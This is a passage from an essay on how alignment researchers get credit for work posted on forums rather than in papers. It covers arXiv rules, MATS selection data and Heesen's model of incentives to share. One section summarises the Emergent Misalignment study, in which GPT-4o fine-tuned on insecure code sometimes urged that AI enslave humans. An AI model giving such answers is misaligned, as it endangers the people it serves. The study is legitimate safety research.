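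He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get outside feedback and persuade donors that its work deserved support, and it would face social and administrative difficulties. It would also give other researchers less help, though this worried him less. He acknowledged that others might find the same results in the meantime, but he described the loss as duplicated effort and did not mention losing priority, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

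Soares still credited the new research directions to ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself, though he gave no technical details. He also announced that he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is about how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons as it does. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

In a fundraising post, MIRI mentioned this paper alongside another forthcoming one, "The Inner Alignment Problem", by Hubinger and four others. The five published *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019, so anyone can now date and check its claims. Soares's announcement shows only that he believed he had a solution.

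### Can someone who withheld an idea claim priority later?

Suppose another team publishes a solution to the same problem and Soares then releases his notes from 2018. The case for giving him priority is that he had the solution years earlier and said so publicly. If he withheld it because he thought it might be dangerous, denying him credit would punish him for being careful and reward people who publish without thinking about the risks.

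He could have strengthened this claim without revealing his notes by publishing a hash of them, which is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different code, and in practice nobody can work out the text of a long file from its code. When he released the notes, anyone could have recalculated the code and confirmed that the file was unchanged.

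The case against crediting Soares is the same as it was for Ines, who had described blind-spot drift only in a private email. Nobody could use or check the solution while Soares withheld it. In Merton's terms, he would be asking for the reward without making the result public. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether someone withheld a result for safety or to keep an advantage over competitors. Hashes don't solve this, and they allow a new form of flag-planting, in which a researcher could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

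A claim is even harder to judge when there is no text to check. *Timeline of decision theory* mentions that Joshua Von Korff had apparently devised a method that gave the same answers to two standard problems as functional decision theory later did. The timeline places this before LessWrong's launch in February 2009, but notes that its source doesn't make clear when he had the idea or whether he wrote it up. He may deserve a lot of credit, but nobody can compare his method with Dai's or Yudkowsky's without knowing what it was.

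The case against seems stronger. The team that published the solution should have priority for it, and Soares should have priority only for announcing in 2018 that he had found one. His notes could still show that he hadn't copied the team, and a historian could fairly write that he found the solution earlier. A funder assessing his ability should also count it in his favour.

If the team had seen his notes, it would owe him at least an acknowledgement, and probably an offer of co-authorship. Similarly, if one of the nine people who read Mara's shared document had posted about blind-spot drift before she did, that person would have been the first to make it public but couldn't honestly have presented it as their own. The document's history and the other eight readers could have supported Mara's account. If posting first were enough to take the credit from her, researchers would have good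 reason to stop showing each other drafts.

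## Publishing both informally and formally

A researcher who has posted an idea on a forum can still turn it into a paper. Dual publishing means releasing the same work as a forum post and as a preprint or reviewed paper. It would solve part of Mara's problem, since forum readers would see her idea early and academics would have a version in a format they are used to citing. But writing the second version takes time, arXiv may reject it, and later authors have to choose which version to cite.

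### Which version comes first

Authors who post first get comments while they can still change the paper. Turner's team posted its steering work first, and months before the preprint came out, critics pointed out what was missing from its comparison with earlier research. The post also gives each claim in it a public date. The paper will carry a later date, because arXiv assigns a paper's number when it announces the paper and never backdates it, according to its help page *Availability of submissions*. Moderation can delay the announcement further. Authors who want the earlier date to count therefore have to cite their own post.

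Submitting a paper based on an earlier post is awkward in double-blind review, where authors and reviewers aren't supposed to know each other's names. Writing "in our earlier post" would identify the authors, so they usually cite themselves in the third person. A reviewer may then conclude that the submission mostly repeats someone else's post. Leaving the post out is riskier, because a reviewer who finds it may suspect plagiarism.

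Other authors finish the paper first, then post a summary. Forum comments come too late to change an experiment's design, but the authors can still upload a revised version to arXiv. They can also wait for the reviews before posting the summary. If they release both on the same day, the two versions have the same date, but the post, which carries their names, may reach reviewers who would never have looked for the preprint.

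| Sequence | Forum comments arrive | Date of the idea | Double-blind review | Later citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post, then paper | Before the paper is finished | The post's, if readers know of it | A search may turn up the named post | Split at first, then mostly to the paper |
| Paper, then summary post | In time for a revision | The preprint's | The post can wait | Mostly to the paper |
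| Both at once | In time for a revision | The same for both | Named versions circulate during review | Mostly to the paper |

Google Scholar may not merge the post with the paper, which would split citations between them. Authors can reduce the split by stating at the top of the post which version to cite, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

### The case for putting posts on arXiv

In August 2022 Jan Brauner, an AI safety researcher, argued on LessWrong that many forum posts could easily be on arXiv. There they would appear in Google Scholar and in the newsletters that pick out new papers. They would also collect visible citations, which attract more readers, who may cite the paper in turn. He thought a preprint would better protect authors against someone who built a little on a post and then claimed the whole idea, though he wasn't sure.

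Brauner wanted only a minority of LessWrong posts on arXiv, such as Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* and Ajeya Cotra's long report on when transformative AI might arrive. He wrote that if a post already looked like a paper, making a PDF might be enough and the submission could take less than an hour. One commenter with 28 papers on arXiv usually needed under 15 minutes to upload a finished paper, but producing the paper takes more work.

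Issa Rice logged the time it took to turn an informal post into a paper. The post presented a model of the reasons people give for working on agent foundations, the basic theory of how an ideal agent would reason. Rice spent perhaps 20 hours writing the post and 89 turning it into a paper. David Manheim, the co-author, estimated that he had added another 20 to 60 hours and that the total for the paper was closer to 150, which surprised him. Adding his hours to Rice's 89 gives 109 to 149, so 150 is the top of the range.

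Manheim thought the extra writing, figures and citations had improved the work, but that adopting a scholarly tone and struggling with margins and diagrams had added nothing. Converting a larger project doesn't seem to take much more time or money. Manheim had helped to turn a series of posts on modelling AI risk into a report for arXiv. The project had taken at least 1,000 hours, probably nearer 3,000, but the conversion took only a few dozen hours and a couple of thousand dollars for editing. The team kept its screenshots as diagrams and didn't use LaTeX.

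Dan Hendrycks strongly supported putting the forums' best work on arXiv, but suggested that a post probably didn't belong there if its content had taken less than 300 hours to create. He worried about annoying the moderators, who had warned some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. Even 300 hours on a suitable topic wouldn't guarantee acceptance, he said, and most people's first research project wouldn't be good enough.

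A LessWrong developer had almost finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs and offered to complete it. Several people were keen, but Hendrycks thought automatic export probably wouldn't work, because moderators expected papers in the standard conference format.

His 300-hour rule is a useful warning to people who want to upload every rough idea. It is less convincing as a test of quality, because it measures how long the work took, and someone may find a good classification or a short proof in a week.

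### Goodhart's law, from post to preprint

One of the field's most useful classifications took well under 300 hours. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, posted a list of four ways Goodhart's law can operate. Suppose someone wants V but can only measure a substitute, U.

In the regressional case, U equals V plus some random error X:

U = V + X.

The option with the highest U tends to have a high X as well, so its V turns out lower than expected from U. In the extremal case, U and V are correlated in ordinary conditions but not at the extreme values that strong optimisation reaches. In the causal case, they are correlated only because something else affects both, so raising U does not raise V. In the adversarial case, other people learn what is being measured and raise U to serve their own aims.

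Manheim had often discussed the subject with Garrabrant and had written about it on another blog. He pushed for a paper, and the two released *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* on arXiv in March 2018, with Manheim as first author. He estimated that the discussion around the post took about 50 hours and that converting the post into a paper took about 100, shared with Garrabrant and the people who helped edit and proofread. Some of the 100 hours were spent on points where Manheim disagreed with the post, so the paper extended the original as well as reformatting it.

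Manheim reported in 2022 that the paper had received seven citations in its first year and 50 since, and he thought the exposure had been very worthwhile. Researchers still cite the preprint, as Großmann and the AI Security Institute group did in 2026. The institute's citation is more telling because its researchers were willing to cite forum posts but chose the preprint here.

Garrabrant lost little by this because he is an author of both versions, though readers who know only the preprint will date his idea three months late and see Manheim's name first. The same shift would do more harm to someone like Mara, whose name isn't on the paper that people cite.

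Manheim also said he regretted a paper on "dynamic safety envelopes", which he had put on arXiv without realising that Paul Christiano and others had already published better work on the subject. ArXiv's moderators accepted it, but they can't be expected to know the literature on every topic, so a paper's appearance on arXiv is weak evidence that its idea is new.

### Two posts that arXiv rejected

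Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's 2022 post on grokking was more technical than Garrabrant's and reported experiments, but it met with more difficulty. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then becomes good at new ones much later in training. Nanda and Lieberum studied a network that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113.

They worked out how the trained network did it. Arithmetic with remainders goes round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and the network had learned to represent each number by sines and cosines, which describe positions on a circle. It then combined them using the identity

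cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w sets how far each step goes round the circle.

Nanda submitted a PDF printout of the post to arXiv, which rejected it. According to Hendrycks, the arXiv moderator Tom Dietterich seemed to have liked the content, so the format was probably the problem. Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to convert the post into LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason. Nanda took this as evidence against the claim that putting posts on arXiv was easy, though he conceded that it might still be worth the effort.

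In January 2023 Nanda, Lieberum and three co-authors, among them Jacob Steinhardt, released *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which arXiv accepted and ICLR published that year. The new paper measured changes inside the network during training and found that the circular method formed gradually, before the sudden improvement an observer would notice. Because the paper differed from the earlier versions in content as well as presentation, its acceptance doesn't show what had been wrong with them.

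Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with his series on brain-like AI. He hired someone to write conversion scripts and made a PDF of the whole series, but arXiv rejected it without explanation. He thought the possible reasons were that it had a single column and wasn't in LaTeX, the tone was casual, some pictures were jokes, and the content combined disciplines in an unusual way without much mathematics. He put it on OSF instead and was satisfied with that.

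Other authors had no trouble. One person got a Word document through by making it look like a LaTeX paper. Another commenter claimed that the moderators particularly disliked independent researchers without a PhD, but Manheim had posted papers without an affiliation and never had a problem. There are so few cases, and arXiv explains so little, that authors can't tell how much acceptance depends on formatting and how much on the moderator they get.

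### What arXiv accepts now

The 2022 advice is partly out of date, because arXiv has since tightened its rules several times.

arXiv's October 2025 rule on computer science review articles and position papers affects conceptual work most. The Decoder reported that these papers will probably be rejected unless authors supply proof that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so the rule wouldn't affect the published grokking paper. A taxonomy like Garrabrant and Manheim's, or a paper like Rice's that sets out other people's arguments, is much more likely to count as a review article or position paper. In 2022 Hendrycks recommended arXiv's "Computers and Society" section for conceptual pieces, but that section is part of computer science, so the rule covers it too.

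The endorsement rule of January 2026 still exempts some newcomers. *Math Endorsement* lists two conditions for automatic endorsement in mathematics: an institutional address, and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted and the newcomer has claimed on arXiv. Anyone else needs a person to endorse them. Each paper's abstract page has a link showing which of its authors can endorse, and arXiv advises newcomers to look among the papers they cite. Mara could start there, but arXiv considers it inappropriate to email many potential endorsers at once. In 2022, Brauner and another commenter offered to endorse forum authors or help them find endorsers, and such offers are more useful now.

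On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited each author to two new submissions per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Kat Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions that September, about twice as many as two years earlier, leading to almost 9,000 support tickets. According to The Insider, submissions to the artificial intelligence section had grown more than sixfold over those two years. Total submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported.

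A limit of two papers a month is plenty for almost any alignment researcher, but rejected papers count towards it, as The Insider noted. If Nanda had submitted both of his rejected versions in one month under this rule, he would have had to wait until the next month to try again.

The limit is a bigger obstacle to paying one person to convert and submit the best posts for everybody, an idea that several commenters liked in 2022. A co-authored paper counts only toward the uploader's limit, so someone running such a service could upload at most 24 papers a year, including rejected ones. arXiv also tells endorsers to endorse only people who are submitting their own work. The service could still do the conversion, but the authors would need to upload the papers and, if they were new to arXiv, find their own endorsers.

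AI tools have probably made the formatting itself much less work than it was when Rice kept a log, but they also make it easier to be careless. Phrases that can reveal unchecked AI text include a chatbot's offer to make further changes and, in an example from Times Higher Education, an instruction to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. An author who used a model to convert a post and missed such a line could get a one-year ban even if the research was sound.

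### "Emergent Misalignment"

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a recent success, started as a paper, so nobody had to convert a post into one. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

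| Date | Version |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Preprint submitted to arXiv |
| 25 February 2025 | Summary on LessWrong |
| July 2025 | Paper at ICML |
| 14 January 2026 | Article in *Nature*, with a new title |

The preprint and the post appeared too close together to raise a question of priority between them. ICML's deadline had been 30 January, so reviewers were still assessing the anonymous submission while the named versions were attracting wide attention. The conference allows this, but some reviewers had probably seen the names.

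The four versions aren't interchangeable. After ICML accepted the paper, Betley and colleagues added results to the preprint about how the effect develops during training and whether it occurs in base models, which have had no training as assistants. The *Nature* article has a different title, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, so a reader searching for the original title could miss it. Someone who cites "Betley and colleagues, 2025" for a result about base models needs to cite the revised preprint, because the conference paper doesn't contain that result.

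This path shows that early, informal publication needn't keep work out of a leading journal. But it offers little guidance to someone with a forum post and no paper, since the team had a surprising experimental result, a finished manuscript and a well-known senior author, Owain Evans.

### More readers or closer scrutiny

Some forum writers doubt that a paper is worth writing at all. In the EA Forum discussion of academic publishing, the participant who thought hardly anyone searches academic databases also claimed, without offering data, that the average high-effort post on LessWrong or the EA Forum gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort.

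An academic replied that the comparison was unfair, because authors can publish a paper and link to it on the forum. The participant answered that such link posts lose about 80% of their readers, especially when they link to long PDFs that are hard to read on a phone. If both of his figures are right, a paper with 100 academic readers would gain 200 more from a bare link, while a proper post would have had 1,000. That is a good reason to publish a readable summary with the paper, but hardly a reason not to write the paper.

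Another commenter estimated that peer-reviewed papers get about 30 citations on average and that reads outnumber citations by ten to a hundred times. On those figures, an average paper has between 300 and 3,000 readers, which would make the tenfold claim look doubtful for most posts. But a few famous papers raise the average, and the "reads" that sites count may include people who read only the abstract. Neither side has measured how many people read the same work in each form.

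The academic also argued that research benefits far more from the attention of the world's leading expert than from that of an average forum reader, and that very few subjects have their leading experts on the EA Forum. Alignment may be one of the few that do.

Manheim argues for formal writing mainly because it improves the work, rather than because it reaches more readers. In a 2023 Alignment Forum discussion, he warned that authors can easily think they are making progress when reviewers would quickly see that the work is incomplete or duplicates research the authors have never heard of. He wrote for both journals and forums, and found that writing for journals forced him to think more clearly.

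The disputes over steering vectors and causal scrubbing partly support Manheim, since readers of both posts wanted a better comparison with earlier research. However, forum commenters noticed the problem in both cases, and a preprint wouldn't necessarily have helped, because arXiv's moderators don't ask for missing comparisons. Manheim recommended starting with preprints and acknowledged that they get less feedback than reviewed papers. Authors may learn something from writing a preprint, but they learn much less if they only reformat the post.

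A researcher working on neuroscience and alignment replied that conference papers could cut the actual research some people did by half or more, by influencing which projects they chose. He reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and sending cold emails. When he contacted authors about their peer-reviewed papers, they sometimes told him he might be the first person to have read one in detail, apart from close collaborators and referees. Manheim thought this approach could work well, but that few people were so proactive and that early-career researchers would find it harder to be taken seriously without papers.

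### When conversion is worth the time

The logged hours allow a rough calculation. Suppose a conversion takes h hours, and a share q of them improves the work itself and would have been worth spending anyway. The chance that arXiv accepts the paper is p. If it does, the paper saves s hours for each research group that would otherwise have missed the post and repeated the work. The author's time pays for itself once the number of such groups reaches

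n = h(1 − q) / (p × s).

Take Rice and Manheim's 150 hours, and suppose that a third of them improved the work, that arXiv would accept the paper four times out of five, and that each group saves 25 hours. Only the 150 is a real figure. The result is

n = 150 × ⅔ / (0.8 × 25) = 5.

The Goodhart paper took 100 hours, so under the same assumptions n is about 3.3, and four groups would be enough. The paper had 57 citations by 2022. Some of the citing researchers would have found the post anyway, and many probably cited the paper in passing without saving any time, but it seems likely that at least four groups benefited.

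The answer depends heavily on p. If arXiv would accept Rice and Manheim's paper only two times out of five, the number of groups doubles to ten. Mara's post is short, so she might convert it in 30 hours, but it contains a conjecture without results. If that leaves her with a one-in-ten chance, she needs

n = 30 × ⅔ / (0.1 × 25) = 8.

Her shorter conversion is therefore less likely to be worth the work than Rice and Manheim's long one. She could improve her chances by running a small version of the two-overseer experiment, because a text that reports results is harder to mistake for a position paper. She could also post a PDF on OSF or Zenodo in an afternoon. It wouldn't reach the readers who follow arXiv's daily listings, but it would give the university group a fixed, dated document to cite.

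The calculation leaves out any benefit to the author's reputation and assumes that the author has to rework a finished post. Manheim thought that people who wrote their forum posts more clearly in the first place could turn them into papers with much less additional effort. An author who expects to write a paper later can save some of Rice's 89 hours by keeping a list of references and comparing the post with earlier work while drafting it.

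## How unequal credit affects careers and the choice to publish

If Mara wants to leave programming for alignment research, she has to persuade people who have never heard of blind-spot drift that she can do the work. How much her June post helps depends on who reads her application. A research mentor can open the link and judge the argument, while an immigration officer needs a document that fits a legal category.

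### What gatekeepers say they count

The fellowships through which many people enter the field are the most open to posts. MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, accepts about 4–7% of applicants. Its advice to applicants lists blog posts, publications and open-source projects as evidence of research ability. It also recommends posting because a public record helps people get strong references. Better references may be the main benefit of posting, since MATS has called specific references from known researchers significant signals. Mara's post could help her indirectly if a researcher read it, worked with her and later vouched for her.

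A post alone is unlikely to get someone into MATS. According to *Applying to MATS*, the ideal technical applicant has research experience, generally at postgraduate level, though several past fellows got in without expecting to. MATS explains that mentors often interview applicants and set work tests before ranking the ones they want. Neel Nanda's test has taken about 12 hours. Such tests help unknown applicants by giving mentors something to judge besides a name and a list of papers, but they also favour people who have time to do them.

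The MATS Residency, a separate programme, doesn't require a PhD, a research job or an extensive publication record, and it welcomes people whose best work is unpublished or confidential. SPAR, another programme that matches applicants with mentors, advises technical applicants to do independent research, perhaps starting with a replication, and policy applicants to collect writing samples, perhaps by starting a blog. SPAR mentors use their own criteria, so they could value the same post very differently.

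Laboratories can also give credit for posts when hiring. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants who have done interesting independent research, written a thoughtful blog post or contributed to open source to put that at the top of their résumé. About half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no previous experience of machine learning. For a job on its interpretability team, Anthropic asked for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. It also wanted people who like writing up their results, even null ones. Forums are useful for sharing null results, which are hard to get into a conference.

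Universities tend to be more conventional. Hiring committees want conference papers, and doctoral applicants depend heavily on letters from people who have supervised their research. A professor who reads the Alignment Forum might admit a student because of a post, but the professor's colleagues probably wouldn't know what the Forum is.

Visa officials have less freedom. Applicants for the O-1A, a US visa for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science, normally need at least three of eight kinds of evidence unless they have won a major international award. One kind is authorship of scholarly articles in professional journals or other major media, and a LessWrong post probably doesn't qualify. Another is original contributions of major significance, and a post might count if experts explained its influence. Citations would help to show that influence, so a reference that gives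 the author as "Alignment Forum" could weaken the real author's visa application as well as deny them recognition.

It is harder to tell how much grantmakers value formal publication. MATS names several that can fund independent research, including Coefficient Giving and Manifund. Their willingness to fund people without an institution suggests that they don't insist on an academic record, but it doesn't show how they would compare Mara's post with somebody else's paper.

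### What selection data show

All of this is what organisations say they look for. Data on who gets in and how they do afterwards would be better evidence. MATS has some, but the analyses are unsigned and use small samples.

About 2,200 people applied to the cohort that ran in summer 2026. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest against fixed rubrics, and for experimental research MATS combined the grades as

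score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant. Mentors then chose about 120 of the top 600 or so applicants.

Suppose Mara scores 60 for research skills and a well-published physicist scores 90. If Mara's experience counts as directly relevant and the physicist's as distant, she keeps her 60 points and the physicist drops to 54. A forum writer could therefore score higher than someone with many more papers, provided the language model classifies the post as research.

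MATS also tracked which fellows in earlier cohorts later published papers. In one cohort, 37 of 46 had published. In a recent one, only 12 of 87 had, but those fellows had only about six months to do so. A statistical model based on the fellows' applications predicted moderately well who would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, it ranked the one who published higher 72–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MATS tested the model on the same fellows used to fit it, which inflates its accuracy, and in one cohort the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 54%.

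In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor of how many papers a fellow later published was their publication record when they applied. This is weak evidence that papers are a better sign of ability than posts, because a count of papers misses a fellow whose best later work was a forum post. A programme that selects people for having published and judges itself by whether they publish again can look successful while turning away good researchers who post.

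Mentors' evaluations avoid this circularity. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, human reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation together accounted for about 17% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. MATS also found in three cohorts that coding test scores helped to predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. This may be partly because people with low scores rarely got in, which left little variation among the fellows. Still, the result is a reason for caution about replacing publication counts with another convenient number, such as karma. None of these scores separates forum posts from other work, so the data can't show the value of a post.

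The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Monte MacDiarmid and Hoagy Cunningham both went from outside research to co-writing Anthropic's 2024 paper, which is encouraging. But both had also co-written earlier papers, and people whose posts didn't advance their careers are rarely cited as examples.

### Forums, prizes and funding

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) examines forums as part of how the field recruits people and produces knowledge. Ahmed, a social scientist, and her co-authors analysed four of the field's activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods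 of producing knowledge. In their view, this community's research and community-building reinforce each other.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and takes a job building language models. The student still reads safety papers on the forums after work, so the sites that carry the research have also shaped the student's choice of career. A MATS mentor may have followed much the same path, which helps explain why a post can count for far more with the mentor than with a university committee. Prizes can also reward work without a journal, but the judges who decide what is good may belong to the same community.

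Money also came from inside the community. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was putting money from his cryptocurrency business into the field. His FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. Ahmed said the professors thought of it as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideology behind it. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, which shows how risky it is to build a career on recognition from a few donors. Ahmed also said that she and some of her colleagues had seen forum users suggest playing down a project's links to effective altruism. Doing so could keep readers from knowing who paid for the work and whose approval its author may have needed.

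The study mainly describes a culture. It can't show how often a post leads to a grant, or whether the author would have got the money anyway. Its review process was also unusual. The editors of the *First Monday* special issue gathered papers on AI and power that had struggled to find a publisher, considered the feedback the papers had already received, and had the contributors review each other's work. The editors told Hendrix that many earlier reviewers had found the papers too negative or too general. This kind of review may well have improved the arguments, but it is closer to forum members commenting on each other's drafts than to anonymous conference review.

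Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and left behind academia's baggage, but perhaps also some of its strengths. Individuals risk building a reputation that doesn't transfer to academia. Someone with five excellent posts could be well known to alignment fellowships but look unpublished to a university.

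### Why credit can make scientists share

Rewards also affect whether people publish an idea at all. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) recounts Strevens's earlier argument that the priority rule gives scientists a reason to keep their progress secret until they have made the discovery, because sharing early helps competitors more than it helps the person who shares. All scientists would be better off if everyone shared, but each would gain by holding back, so Strevens thought they needed something like a social contract.

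Heesen replied that many large discoveries consist of smaller ones that earn credit separately. The laser, for example, needed a theory and then a working device. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory and got credit for it, but seem to have lost the race to build the device partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

In Heesen's model, several scientists work through the same stages in the same order. Whoever finishes a stage can publish the result or keep it secret. Publishing earns the credit for that stage and for any earlier ones that nobody has published, but it also lets everyone else move on to the next stage. A scientist who keeps the result secret gets a head start on the next stage and may earn the credit for both, but a rival may take all of that credit instead. The scientist who finishes the last stage always publishes.

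One of Heesen's examples shows when secrecy earns more credit than publishing. Two equally fast scientists compete on a project with two stages. Each stage is worth 16 units of credit, but the second takes a third as long as the first. If both scientists publish as they go, each can expect 16 units. Now suppose one of them, Vera, keeps the first stage secret while her rival still publishes.

Half the time, the rival finishes the first stage before Vera and publishes it. They then compete equally for the second, so Vera can expect 8 units. The other half of the time, Vera finishes first and starts on the easy stage while her rival is still working on the hard one. She has a three-in-four chance of finishing the whole project before the rival catches up, which earns her 32 units. If the rival does catch up and publishes the first stage, she can again expect 8. Her total is

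½ × 8 + ½ × (¾ × 32 + ¼ × 8) = 17.

Her rival can expect only 15, and can do better by keeping secrets too. If both keep secrets, each can expect 16, the same as if both had shared, but they may waste time duplicating each other's work.

The second stage causes the trouble because it pays as much as the first for much less work. Let c be the credit for a stage and λ the speed at which a scientist completes it, so that 1/λ is the expected time. Heesen calls credit proportional if, for every scientist and for any earlier stage j and later stage k,

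cⱼλⱼ ≥ cₖλₖ.

If credit per expected hour of work never rises from one stage to a later one, publishing every stage immediately is the only stable outcome. Anyone who deviates can expect less credit, even if some scientists are much faster than others. The proofs are in Heesen's *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017). Scientists don't have to do the calculation themselves. If they occasionally switch between sharing and withholding and keep whichever earns more credit, they eventually share nearly all the time.

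The condition can easily fail in alignment. Suppose most of the credit for blind-spot drift goes to whoever runs the experiment. A laboratory that can run it in a week earns a lot of credit per hour, so it has a strong reason to withhold the conjecture until it has results. Mara would need months, so she would earn less credit per hour from the experiment and has less reason to wait.

Strevens objected that Heesen's argument covers only results big enough to publish, so raw data, experimental details and half-formed hypotheses would stay hidden. Heesen agreed that scientists share much less of this material, and proposed giving credit for smaller publications as the remedy. A forum is one of the few places where someone can publish such a small contribution under their own name.

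### When posting is worth it

An invented example shows how much credit a post would need. Stage one of a project is worth 0.4 and stage two 0.6. Let d be the fraction of full credit that a forum post receives, so a post with d = 1 earns as much as a paper. An author who posts stage one gets 0.4d and keeps a 50% chance of winning stage two:

0.4d + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4d + 0.30.

An author who withholds it has a 50% chance of still getting full credit for stage one later, because someone else may publish it first, and a 60% chance of winning stage two:

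0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56.

Posting is the better choice only if d exceeds 0.65. It earns 0.70 at full credit, which makes it clearly better, but only 0.50 at half credit, where the author does better not to post.

The break-even value depends on the project:

| Change to the example | Posting wins if d exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Both stages are worth 0.5 | 0.60 |
| The author has only a 5% chance of winning stage two after posting, or 6% after withholding | 0.52 |
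| A crowded topic leaves only a 30% chance of stage-one credit after withholding | 0.45 |

An outsider without the computing power for stage two has little lead to protect, so a smaller reward is enough to make posting worthwhile. But outsiders may also get a smaller reward. If readers remember a well-known researcher's post and forget an unknown researcher's, d might be 0.8 for the well-known researcher and 0.4 for the unknown one. With those values in the original example, the well-known researcher would post and the unknown one would withhold. Unequal credit could then make the forums lose ideas from unknown researchers, whom nobody would think to ask.

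The example assumes that an author who waits can publish later for full credit. Mara may not be able to, since arXiv might well reject her conjecture. If her only alternative to posting is never publishing, posting earns her more credit even if d is small.

### Motives the model leaves out

Forum writers want more than formal credit. A post may bring its author comments, friends and invitations even if no paper cites it. If these are worth r to the author, posting is the better choice when 0.4d + 0.30 + r exceeds 0.56. At half credit, r only has to exceed 0.06. These rewards might explain why people keep posting on forums that academics rarely cite, though newcomers, whose posts may get few replies, benefit less from them.

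Others mainly want somebody to use the idea, as Sharkey and his co-authors did with their early post on sparse autoencoders. In the model, a competitor's success is the author's loss, but someone who wants safer AI may be delighted when a better-equipped team finishes the work. For such an author, withholding an idea to protect a small lead makes little sense at any value of d. Relying on this motive would still be a mistake, because even altruists need salaries, and employers look at what they have published.

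Fear of spreading dangerous knowledge, by contrast, discourages publication. MIRI withheld most of its research after 2018 because of this fear and expected to lose recruits and donations as a result, so it doesn't seem to have been seeking more credit. In the model, MIRI looks the same as a team that hides results to win a race. If d rose to 1, the competitive team would publish, but MIRI might still withhold its work. More credit for sharing isn't always an improvement, because it might lead a less scrupulous author to publish something harmful.

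The MATS Residency's openness to confidential work is useful because a researcher who withholds a risky result can still get some career credit for it. In the model, this makes withholding more attractive to everyone, including people who are only protecting a lead. That drawback seems acceptable if reviewers can ask why the work is secret.

### What the proposed remedies would change

Suppose a post now gets half of full credit. Posting is then worth 0.06 less than withholding, and d has to rise by more than 0.15 to make up the difference.

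Better citation norms would raise d directly. If authors reliably cited the posts they used, and d rose to 0.7, posting would earn 0.58 and be the better choice. Citing a post takes almost no effort, and it also helps authors who aren't applying for anything. But later authors can cite a post only if they know about it, and a citation in an appendix won't help with an employer who never sees it.

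Credit for posts in hiring depends less on strangers. Any laboratory or fellowship can decide to read posts without waiting for the rest of the field, and Anthropic and MATS already invite applicants to show theirs. The effect depends on where the author wants to work. Suppose these employers give a post 0.9 of full credit and universities give it 0.3. If an author attaches a weight w to employers who read posts and 1 − w to universities, posting wins when

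0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.65,

which means that w must exceed about 0.58. Someone applying mainly to alignment organisations should post, while someone who wants to keep an academic career open may have reason to wait. There is also a risk of encouraging flag-planting if busy reviewers count posts instead of reading them.

A reviewed outlet for posts could help more with universities and visa officials, who often can't judge the work themselves. *Against EA community received wisdom* argues for peer review in general on the grounds that decision-makers lack the time and often the ability to evaluate technical work, and that governments rely on peer review whenever they can. In the example, suppose a post that passes review gets 0.9 of full credit and one that fails gets 0.4. With a 60% chance of passing, the average is 0.7, so posting is worthwhile. With a 50% chance, the average is 0.65, and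 the author gains nothing by posting. The review would have to come after publication, because authors who waited months for a decision could lose stage one to somebody else.

Such an outlet would also need good reviewers. In a discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts*, one commenter was not excited about simply extending LessWrong's annual review to the Alignment Forum. The commenter predicted, without much confidence, that reviewers wouldn't engage well with technical details, because typical forum commenters seemed to know too little machine learning to judge them. The format would matter less than who the reviewers were, how much time they spent and what they got out of it. If reviewers were careless, universities would soon ignore the outlet, and d would return to its original value.

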